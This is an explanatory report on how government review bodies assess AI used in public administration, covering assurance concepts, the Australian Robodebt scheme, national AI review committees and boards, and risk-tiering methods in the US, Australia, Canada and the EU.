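# How Government Review Bodies Assess AI-Run Processes, and the Standards They Use

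## What a review body assesses when AI runs part of a public process

Public agencies have used computers for decades to calculate payments and match records. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to read files, draft advice and recommend decisions, and governments have set up boards, committees and panels to examine these uses. AI governance boards, review committees, engineering safety boards and auditors each do part of this work, and this report calls them all "review bodies". A review body has to judge whether people can rely on a public procedure in which software does some of the work, and the process of reaching that judgement is called assurance.

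### What assurance means

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance, a term from accountancy, as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, document, product or organisation. For example, an engineer might measure a program's accuracy by running 500 old claims through it and counting the mistakes. Somebody must then evaluate whether that count is tolerable and communicate the findings to the people who will depend on the program, in a form they can check.

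Testing only supplies evidence for assurance. An audit compares what an organisation does, or what its software produces, with a norm. A compliance auditor checks whether the organisation follows policies and laws, while a bias auditor checks whether inputs and outcomes are unfair to particular groups. In certification, which communicates the results of assurance, a certifier attests that something meets a standard. Permission to operate differs from all of these because it is a decision by an official with the authority to make it. That official may approve a system on little evidence in an emergency, or refuse a well-tested one because the law forbids its use.

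The UK government adds that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". By that measure, experts who give their opinion of a system without naming the standard they judged it against are giving advice, however good the opinion.

### A benefits office, and three things to examine

In a hypothetical case, an office receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, summarises each file and recommends "pay", "refuse" or "refer". A caseworker reads the summary and signs the decision.

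The model is the trained program alone, and its supplier may sell the same one to many other customers. The system is the model plus the technical parts around it, including the scanner that turns paper into text, the written instructions that tell the model what to look for, and the caseworker's screen. The process includes the system, the benefit rules, the claimants' records, the caseworkers and their workload, the outgoing letters, and the appeals.

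A fault can occur at any of these levels. The model may summarise well while the scanner drops the back page of every doctor's letter. Or the scanner and model may both work well while caseworkers with four minutes per claim sign whatever appears. A supplier's test results usually cover only the model, which matters more when the office relies on a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) that it cannot inspect. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) lists ensuring lawful use among the purposes of assurance. Testing the model alone cannot establish that its use is lawful, because lawfulness depends on what officials do with the output.

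Engineers test whether a system works through verification and validation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that the system fulfils its specified requirements, according to the international standards collected in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*. Validation means checking that the system meets the needs of the people concerned in the setting where it will run, as SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* records. If the benefits office requires every summary to list every document in the file, a clerk can verify that by counting. Validating the summaries means checking whether caseworkers who read them reach the decisions the law requires, which a count of documents can't show. A diagram from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, shows both checks applied to the requirements and the design as well as to the finished product, so a reviewer can find that a requirement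 is wrong before anyone writes code.

Quality, which means meeting requirements, is likewise distinct from safety, which means keeping the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Suppose the office's contract requires 99 per cent of summaries to mention every document that bears on the claim, and the system achieves 99.2. It meets the requirement but still leaves something out of 800 files a year. If the missing papers are mostly medical letters from people too ill to work, some of those people will lose their income. How many depends on which omissions caseworkers catch and how fast an appeal restores payment, and the contract covers neither. If the system instead marks 40,000 claims "refer" where the contract allows 20,000, it fails the quality requirement, but no claimant is worse off as long as the office has enough specialists to clear the queue on time.

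### Robodebt

A much larger real case comes from Australia. From July 2015 to November 2019, its federal government ran an automated scheme to find and recover overpaid social security benefits, which became known as Robodebt. The later public inquiry described "a system of business rules" with no ability to depart from them, as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt was therefore not AI under the definition that the OECD's member countries approved in 2023, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A review body whose remit covers only AI, strictly defined, could have declined to review it. The Australian Government's 2024 framework is broader and suggests that staff consider assurance whenever the project team, the vendor or the public believes that a service uses AI.

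*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved a first settlement with the scheme's victims, set out how the scheme worked.

1. The law tests income fortnight by fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depended on them.
2. The scheme took a person's employment income from tax office records, which covered a longer period, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. This is income averaging.
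3. It compared the average with what the person had reported. Where the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income information.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little, the system treated the average as real income, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt.
5. The Commonwealth could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, or sue, and could add a penalty.

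An invented example, with simpler rates than the real ones, shows the fault. A student has a casual job with an employer who keeps her on the books all year. For ten fortnights she earns A$1,300 each and claims no benefit. For the other 16 she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income, and receives the full benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The tax office has only her total income for the year, A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights.

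| For each of the 16 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$400 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |
| Apparent debt over 16 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,200 |

She owes nothing, but she gets a bill for A$3,200 unless she can produce old payslips. If *b(y)* is the benefit due for a fortnight with income *y*, the law requires adding up *b(y)* using the actual income in each fortnight on benefit. The scheme used the average income for every fortnight instead. The two sums are equal when earnings are steady but may differ when earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the assumption of steady earnings fits students especially badly,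 because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

According to Murphy, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later withdrew the debts and promised refunds. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million agreed earlier, and noted many documented deaths connected to the assertion of a debt. Ministers had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure. The New Daily put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion in *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

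The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. She called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. The commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Passages that Beach reproduces show that lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and that a minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. By March the proposal on its way to Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

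### Why a test of accuracy would have passed it

If a review body had ordered a thorough test of the software in 2016, the testers could have drawn 10,000 records, done each division by hand, applied the benefit rates and found that every result matched the program's. The software would also have passed formal verification, in which engineers use mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies its requirements, because the specification called for averaging and the program averaged. The fault was in the requirement itself, which neither test would have examined.

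The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the system in Glenn (2017), *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching*, published by iTnews, reports that after looking at the business rules he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. He also noted that explanations from recipients cleared about 20 per cent of the discrepancies, in line with the older manual process. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because only people who managed to answer could clear a discrepancy this way, and Murphy recorded that many had great trouble finding payslips and bank statements from years before. Matching the manual process also doesn't show that the manual process was right.

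Glenn did criticise the scheme's testing and staff training, and *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (The Register, 2017) reported his finding that the agency knew of flaws and did little about them. But his sentence about accuracy was useful to the government. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, tweeted the same day that the system "calculates debt accurately", as Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink’s “Deficient” Robo-Debt System* recorded. Beach noted that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the Ombudsman's report had been procured through deception involving the Department of Social Services. Even a careful reviewer can be misled when the agency under review supplies the facts. The Commission recommended, among other remedies, a legal duty on agencies to assist the Ombudsman and a stronger power to obtain information.

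The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office later said that automation had changed the department's fact-finding, making it willing to decide on poorer information. The main savings, as Computerworld reported in *Ombudsman*, came from making individuals supply details that the department would otherwise have requested from employers. A reviewer who checks only whether the arithmetic is sound will miss this change in the process.

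A better test would have compared the asserted debts with real payslips. It would have exposed false debts like the student's, but not correct debts that lacked a valid decision. Under Murphy's declarations, a decision was invalid if officials relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. A debt could therefore be exactly right by chance and still have no valid decision behind it. The Commonwealth argued in court that some recipients really had owed money. Perhaps they had, but it still needed evidence before it demanded payment.

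### What a reviewer has to ask

Any reviewer of an AI-assisted process needs to know what can go wrong, how often it happens, what evidence would reveal it, who is responsible for it, and when approval of the process expires.

The benefits office's list of what can go wrong should include much more than bad summaries, such as a caseworker who signs without reading, a refusal letter too vague to appeal against, and a benefit rule that the office has misread and written into the model's instructions. Robodebt falls into the last category. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful.

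A review body needs to express frequency as a count of people as well as a percentage, because 0.8 per cent sounds small even when it means 800 claimants. Frequency also depends on volume. Robodebt began as a pilot, and LSJ reports that it was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by the end of 2016.

The evidence may be a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, or something simpler. Either way, the reviewer should ask who gathered it and whether outsiders can check it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind compliance measures and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little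 about the structural causes of such schemes.

Accountability requires more than a caseworker's signature, because somebody must also answer for the rule, the system and the decision to keep using it. Robodebt shows how hard it is to establish responsibility afterwards. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Documents the Royal Commission later uncovered supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers, but the parties settled it without a trial.

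An approval should also list the events that end it. For the benefits office, these might be a new version of the model, an amendment to the benefit rules, a cut in the time caseworkers have for each file, or a run of successful appeals. The Australian Government's framework calls for reassessing the risks when a significant change occurs at any phase of a system's life. Adverse rulings should also prompt a reassessment. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The Commonwealth did not appeal these rulings to a court, yet it continued the scheme for another two and a half years.

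## Government bodies that review AI, and their powers

Tribunals ruled against the income averaging used in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but each ruling decided only one person's debt, and the scheme continued. Most of the bodies that governments have since created to review AI could not have stopped it either, because agencies can reject their advice. These bodies differ in who must refer cases to them, who their members are, what evidence they see, whether their findings are binding, and whether those findings are public.

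### The two Australian committees

Australia's federal government announced its AI Review Committee in June 2026. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which runs it, the committee gives non-binding advice on new AI uses that are still rated high-risk after the agency responsible for them has planned safeguards, and on uses that the responsible agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It also examines serious incidents once the responsible agency has finished its own response.

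The risk rating after safeguards depends heavily on how well the agency believes those safeguards work. Managers at the benefits office might rate the risk of a missed medical letter as low because a caseworker reads every summary, even though that caseworker has only four minutes per claim. They might then see no need to consult the committee.

All six members of the federal AI oversight committee are federal officials. The chair, Chris Fechner, heads the Digital Transformation Agency, and the others come from the AI Safety Institute, the privacy regulator, the cyber security office, the Public Service Commission and the tax office. In *Trust*, its 2025 plan for the committee, the government promised to draw on guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who has no seat. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted the all-government membership with an earlier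 review of the public service, which had urged the service to look outward and recruit more people from outside.

Funding and appointments also bear on the committee's independence. The Minister for Finance appoints the members, and her department leads the drive to adopt AI. The whole plan costs A$225.2 million over four years, according to the Department of Finance's briefing paper *APS AI Plan* (2026). This includes A$7.7 million to strengthen AI governance and set up the committee, and A$166.4 million for the Department of Finance and the Digital Transformation Agency to expand a government AI platform and build a chat assistant. The chair's agency therefore has a stake in the kind of product his committee reviews. The Privacy Commissioner, who holds an independent statutory office, partly offsets this.

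The committee has had little time to build a record. Poole (2026), the Digital Transformation Agency's deputy head, told a forum of audit committee chairs on 17 July that the committee had held its first meeting. The agency had promised to publish the committee's terms of reference after that meeting and communiqués from later ones. The government expected the committee to be fully operational by late 2026.

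New South Wales has a stricter referral rule. Under the terms in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, state agencies must submit to the committee any system that the state's assessment framework rates as high or critical risk. For example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for services counts as high risk, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026). The rating also triggers a privacy assessment and a cybersecurity and legal review, which the committee can use in its review. Ten of the committee's 12 listed members come from outside the state government, including the chair, Ed Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner. The other two are the state's chief digital officer and an assistant police commissioner.

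This committee is more independent than the federal one, but agencies can still go ahead against its advice. Its workload could also become a problem. The state's Auditor-General counted 357 AI tools in 21 of 26 major agencies in 2025, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*. If one in ten needed referral, about 36 cases would go to a committee whose members have other jobs.

Both committees depend on what agencies show them, and neither committee's published description includes a power to compel documents. According to *About the AI Review Committee*, the federal committee considers whether an agency's proposed controls and safeguards are appropriate. The Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt shows the danger of relying on what an agency provides. Poole told the audit chairs that assurance has to look past "the polished committee paper", but a committee can't easily do that if the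 paper is all it receives.

### The British panel

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) looked further outside government for members of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel and gave it less formal authority. The chair, Jeni Tennison, runs the organisation Connected by Data. Tennison's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) describes a pilot in which the panel first met in early March 2026 and again in June. Departments do not have to bring cases to the panel. It advises individual projects, ministers, and the GDS team that promotes responsible use of AI across the public sector.

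By June the panel had begun advising programmes exploring AI tutors for school pupils and the team behind Gov Voice, an AI capability that several public services could reuse. It planned to experiment for the rest of the year and finish its initial term with an independent report. Tennison wrote that the panel is "not a governance body" and cannot provide assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. Some official descriptions of advisory bodies are less careful and use the word "oversight" for advice that an agency may decline.

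Early advice has an advantage over a late veto because changes cost less before the system is built. Tennison reported that language models are hard to evaluate where public bodies lack examples of queries answered well. If the benefits office heard that before signing a contract, it could ask experienced caseworkers to summarise 1,000 old files and use their summaries to judge every bidder. If it heard the same advice after launch, it would have to pay for the test set and perhaps for a different supplier too.

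### American boards and the Chief AI Officer

US federal agencies' own staff apply the binding rules on AI set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies run. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Vought (2025), gave the large agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs each board, with the agency's Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Other members must cover subjects such as cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. An agency may use an existing committee as its board, and outside experts take part only if the board consults them.

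These boards coordinate and govern AI across an agency, but Vought's memorandum does not require them to approve individual uses. The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs, brings the agencies' Chief AI Officers together to coordinate policy and share templates. It does not judge cases, and it will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies review individual uses of AI themselves. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. For each high-impact use, someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments must go to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the official need not follow them. If the benefits office were a US federal agency, its summariser would probably fall under this rule, because Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes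 deciding requests for benefits.

The rules have more force than the reviewer. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum safeguards. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that the Trump administration kept this duty from the Biden version but gave less weight to bias and equity. Friedler contributed to the Biden version, so she is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the text of the Trump memorandum confirms the point. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so enforcement depends on the agency and OMB.

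Within the agency, the Chief AI Officer does much of that enforcement, overseeing compliance and setting up the process for independent review. The officer must also promote AI adoption, and advises on AI investments. The officer can waive a safeguard for a particular application after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A small pilot can go ahead without the full safeguards if the officer certifies it.

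Suppose the benefits office has a backlog of 30,000 claims, and its Chief AI Officer has promised to clear it by spring. Testing the summariser properly would take four months. The same officer then has to decide whether the testing is an unacceptable impediment.

Combining the two jobs is defensible, partly because an officer who helps choose a system can fix its problems before launch, whereas a separate overseer may hear about them late. Waivers are also documented, since the officer must report each one to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. But OMB is itself pressing agencies to adopt AI faster, so it shares the officer's incentive to speed adoption.

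In Australia, Chief AI Officers drive adoption, while separate "AI Accountable Officials" remain responsible for governance, assurance and oversight. The arrangement was still incomplete in May 2026, when the Department of Finance knew of 42 Chief AI Officers, 37 of them in the 104 entities that had to appoint one by the end of June. Separating the roles means that someone without an adoption target takes part in the discussion, although an Accountable Official may still lose an argument with a more powerful colleague.

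### The Pentagon's working council

Vought's memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. The US Department of Defense has its own approach, Responsible AI, based on ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The Responsible AI Working Council is the department's working-level forum for resolving problems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, examined these arrangements at the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during the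 gap that more collaboration could have eased. When the council resumed, it still had no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again".

The division that organises the council had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then, the department had reported 378 AI uses, or 126 for each filled post. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

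GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO selected the ten, and some were at an early stage, so the results can't be generalized to all 378. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

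The Pentagon has long been unclear about who makes decisions on AI. In 2022, the department created a more senior AI governing council. Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, asked which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*. The department's Inspector General (DoD OIG) later found that delays in issuing policy had left the rest of the department unclear about the role of the Chief Digital and AI Office. In August 2025, the head of that office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

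GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both, but GAO cannot enforce its recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that two of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI were still open and that GAO had asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry them out. A charter that sets members' duties and a meeting schedule should stop the council from lapsing, but it would not by itself give the council power over any project.

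### An engineering board that can withhold approval

The US Navy handles explosives differently. In 1967 a rocket fired by accident started a fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal that killed 134 sailors, and the Navy afterwards set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. A team that develops a weapon must bring the board its safety evidence several times. In outline, the reviews follow the weapon's development:

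1. Early on, the team presents the hazards it expects and its plan for controlling them.
2. During design, it shows how the design removes or reduces each hazard. Specialist panels examine matters such as software and fuzes.
3. Before tests that could endanger crews, the board examines the results so far and the risk that remains.
4. Before the weapon enters service, the board considers the full evidence, including storage, handling and training.

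If the board does not agree, the team has to fix the problem or ask a more senior official to formally accept the remaining risk. The developers stay responsible for the weapon throughout. If the benefits office followed a similar sequence, it would hold reviews before the contract, before the designers settle the model's instructions and the caseworker's screen, before a pilot with real claims, and before full use.

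| Body | Who must refer a case | Who sits | Evidence | Effect of findings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian federal committee | Agencies bring uses with high residual risk and others they judge sensitive | Six federal officials | Agency's planned safeguards; its response to incidents | Advice | Communiqués promised |
| New South Wales committee | Agencies must refer high and critical risks | Ten outsiders, two state officials | Agency's risk assessment and related reviews | Advice | No stated duty |
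| UK panel | Nobody | Outside chair and a mixed panel | What project teams present | Advice | Final report planned |
| US agency boards | Each agency decides | Agency officials | Each agency decides | Each agency decides | Agencies publish summaries of waivers |
| US Chief AI Officer Council | Nobody; it coordinates policy | Chief AI Officers and White House officials | No case files | Coordination | No case findings |
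| Pentagon working council | No charter sets this | Defense Department officials | Problems that members raise | No charter sets this | No charter sets this |
| US Navy explosives board | Weapon developers | Navy safety specialists | Hazard analyses, designs and test results | Can withhold agreement | Not routine |

### Whether AI review should bind

The argument for giving an AI review body a similar power has three premises:

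1. An agency gains from deploying AI, while other people bear most of the harm if it fails.
2. Advice costs an agency little to ignore.
3. An outside body can judge the risk well enough to decide.

If all of these hold, an outside body should be able to block a risky use.

Robodebt and a more recent case both support the claim about incentives. Since November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have had to use a tool that sets a person's funding level from the data they enter. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that assessors could not override it, and that many people who sought reassessment after their health declined got a lower level of support. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review. That number doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, but when the tool errs, the harm falls on the older person, who goes without care, and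 not on the department.

However, delay can hurt the same people. Suppose the benefits office's summariser would shorten the wait for a decision by three weeks, and claimants receive nothing while they wait. A six-month veto would affect 50,000 claims and add 150,000 weeks without payment. If the summariser leaves something out of 0.8 per cent of files, it would make 400 such errors. Even if each affected claimant lost 26 weeks of benefit, the total would be 10,400 weeks, and the veto would do far more harm than the system. But if the office has misread a benefit rule and the error wrongly stops payment to one claimant in five for 26 weeks, the loss rises to 260,000 weeks and the veto is right. A board that is blamed for failures but not for delays will tend to refuse in both cases.

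Governments can easily ignore non-binding advice. The Australian government dropped its own lawyers' warnings about Robodebt before the proposal reached Cabinet. It also spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening a separate AI expert body, then scrapped it in February 2026 with little explanation, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. Governments could make advice harder to ignore, without making it binding, by publishing each recommendation beside the agency's reply. This would also show how often agencies follow the advice.

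The usual objection to making a review body's decisions binding is that it blurs responsibility. An agency head whose system harms people could blame the board that approved it. Poole insisted that a committee's advice "does not transfer accountability away from agencies", and a veto would make that position harder to defend. Yet officials can also use favourable advice to deflect blame. The Navy's arrangement reduces the problem because the board's agreement does not relieve the developers of responsibility. A veto might also encourage evasion. Poole warned the audit chairs that managers who find a committee obstructive may bring matters to it later, describe them more narrowly or bypass it, and they would have a stronger reason to do so if the committee could block their projects.

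The weakest premise is that an outside body can judge the risk. The Navy's board repeatedly reviews the same kinds of hazards, using established tests, but an AI committee might consider a benefits summariser one month and a police face-matching tool the next. A committee would have needed a social security lawyer more than a data scientist to catch Robodebt. Tennison acknowledged that her panel does not have deep expertise on every topic and cannot represent every community that AI affects.

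But a reviewer needs much less specialist knowledge to notice that evidence is missing. Any competent committee could see that the benefits office lacks a legal opinion on its instructions to the model, a test on real files, or a named official who answers for the system. This is a reason to give the body a narrower power than a general veto. It could hold back a high-risk use until the agency supplies specified evidence, but it would have to make its own decision by a deadline. A minister could overrule it, but only in writing and in public. Such a power would have been useful against Robodebt, where the missing legal basis mattered more than any fine judgement about risk.

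According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that companies developing frontier AI would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements, which still need legislation. The federal committee's advice on the government's own high-risk uses of AI remains non-binding.

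## Deciding which AI uses need review

Few governments could fully review every use of AI, so they sort uses into tiers by risk and review the top tier most closely. The United States, Australia, Canada and the European Union each sort uses differently, and a small change to the benefits office's summariser can move it out of the top tier in some places but not in others.

### The American "principal basis" test

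Under Vought's memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for certain decisions. These include decisions that affect rights or safety, and decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. A use is still high-impact even if a person approves each decision.

The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, crime prediction, and decisions on benefit requests. An official who determines that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can overturn that determination at any time and must show it to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary.

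The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because the list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official could argue that the AI is only one input among several, so its use is not on the list and needs no written determination. A footnote supports this argument because it allows for AI to be part of a decision process in a listed area without being high-impact.

The benefits office would struggle to make this case. Its caseworkers have four minutes per claim, which leaves them little besides the summary and its recommendation to base a decision on. The summariser is therefore high-impact.

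The office could still postpone the safeguards by running a pilot of limited scale and duration that the Chief AI Officer certifies. During the pilot, claimants must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the safeguards apply "where practicable". The memorandum doesn't define "limited" in numbers, so the officer decides whether 5,000 claims over six months or 50,000 over two years would qualify. A waiver, by contrast, leaves the use rated high-impact. The officer must base a waiver on a risk assessment of that particular system and cannot delegate the decision.

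### Australia's matrix

An Australian federal agency first checks whether a use is in scope. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use is in scope if the AI will materially influence administrative decisions or is designed to use personal data, among other criteria. The benefits summariser meets both. An assessing officer then rates eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to individuals, by judging how likely each is and how bad it would be. The matrix below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an earlier page on the same method.

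| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so one high rating makes the overall rating high. If officers are unsure or disagree, they must choose the higher rating. When all eight ratings are low, a second official can approve the use without a full assessment. Otherwise, the agency must complete the full assessment, change the use until every risk is low, or abandon the use. A high rating also creates extra duties within the agency.

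The rating depends on whether the officer considers the risk to a single claimant or across the whole service. At the benefits office, 0.8 per cent of summaries are faulty, and some of those will cost a claimant money. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes moderate harm as "noticeable negative effects on the public", which fits a sick person losing income. The chance of this happening to any one claimant is below one in a hundred, which an officer might call rare, giving a low rating. Across 100,000 claims, however, it is almost certain to happen to somebody, which gives a high rating. High is the better answer, because officers are meant to judge how likely the risk is "for your AI use case", meaning the whole service. An officer in a hurry could still rate it low in good faith.

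A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a safeguard. Inherent risk is the risk with the agency's standard controls in place, before it adds new ones. Caseworkers at the benefits office have always signed decisions, so the office could argue that their signature is a standard control. But the signature is now a weaker check, because caseworkers read the summary before signing instead of the file.

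The current method is at least stricter than the one Australia piloted in 2024. The pilot version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* told officers to consider planned safeguards when they first rated the risk, so the office could have lowered its rating by promising to train its staff. Planned safeguards now count only towards residual risk, which helps determine whether a use goes to the federal AI Review Committee.

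Australia's exemption for pilots is also narrower than the American one. The Digital Transformation Agency exempts early experiments only if they don't commit the agency running them to anything, harm anyone or add any privacy or security risk. The benefits office could test its summariser on invented claims under that exemption. A trial on real claims, which the American rule might allow, would not qualify because a bad summary could cause someone to lose a payment.

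Agencies must apply the assessment to new uses by 15 December 2026 and check existing uses by 30 April 2027.

### Canada's points score

Canadian departments fill in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data carry the most risk points (55), followed by those about impact on people (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

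If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score *S* is:

- *S = R* if *M* is below 80 per cent of its maximum, which means 61 points or fewer
- *S = 0.85 × R* if *M* is 62 points or more

The department then expresses *S* as a percentage of 169 and reads off the level.

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
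| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose the benefits summariser collects 95 risk points (an invented figure), or 56.2 per cent, which puts it at Level III. The first 61 mitigation points, which are given for safeguards, do not change the score, but the 62nd lowers it by 15 per cent to 80.75 points, or 47.8 per cent, and moves the system down to Level II. Mitigation never removes more than 15 per cent of the risk score, which does limit how much a department can gain from good answers.

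It is harder to defend the rule that a department must select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. If the benefits office's supplier refuses to explain how it trained the model, and leaving those questions unanswered removes 12 risk points, the score falls from 95 to 83. That is 49.1 per cent, or Level II, so the office gets a lower risk rating because it knows less about its own system. Australia's instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt is much safer, especially for a frontier model whose developer discloses little.

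Canada partly makes up for this by requiring departments to repeat the questionnaire before launch and publish the result, so outsiders can challenge the answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes, for example, a machine-learning tool for managing the Employment Insurance workload. The tool scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire and received Level I. The department noted that officers recalculate a file if the claimant inquires about it, but this helps only people who suspect a mistake.

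Canada's rules have the broadest scope of the four. The Government of Canada applies them to "any system, tool or statistical model" that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, so they would have covered Robodebt. Vought's memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a similar system in the United States would not have needed a rating.

### The EU's list and its exceptions

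The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider has to describe. Annex III to the Act lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including policing, education, employment and essential services. One such purpose is helping public authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, provided that it does one of four things:

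1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate matters such as their health or finances.

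A summariser that recommends "refuse" is high-risk because it does more than prepare an assessment, and it probably profiles claimants too. The caseworker's signature does not change this, because human involvement does not alter what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's report on the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, reports that the guidelines also stop providers from avoiding the rating by splitting a system into modules. The benefits office therefore could not call its summariser and its recommender two systems and claim an exception for the first.

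The office might also have to do the classifying itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. If the office bought an ordinary chat assistant and used it for claims, it could take on the provider's duties without developing anything.

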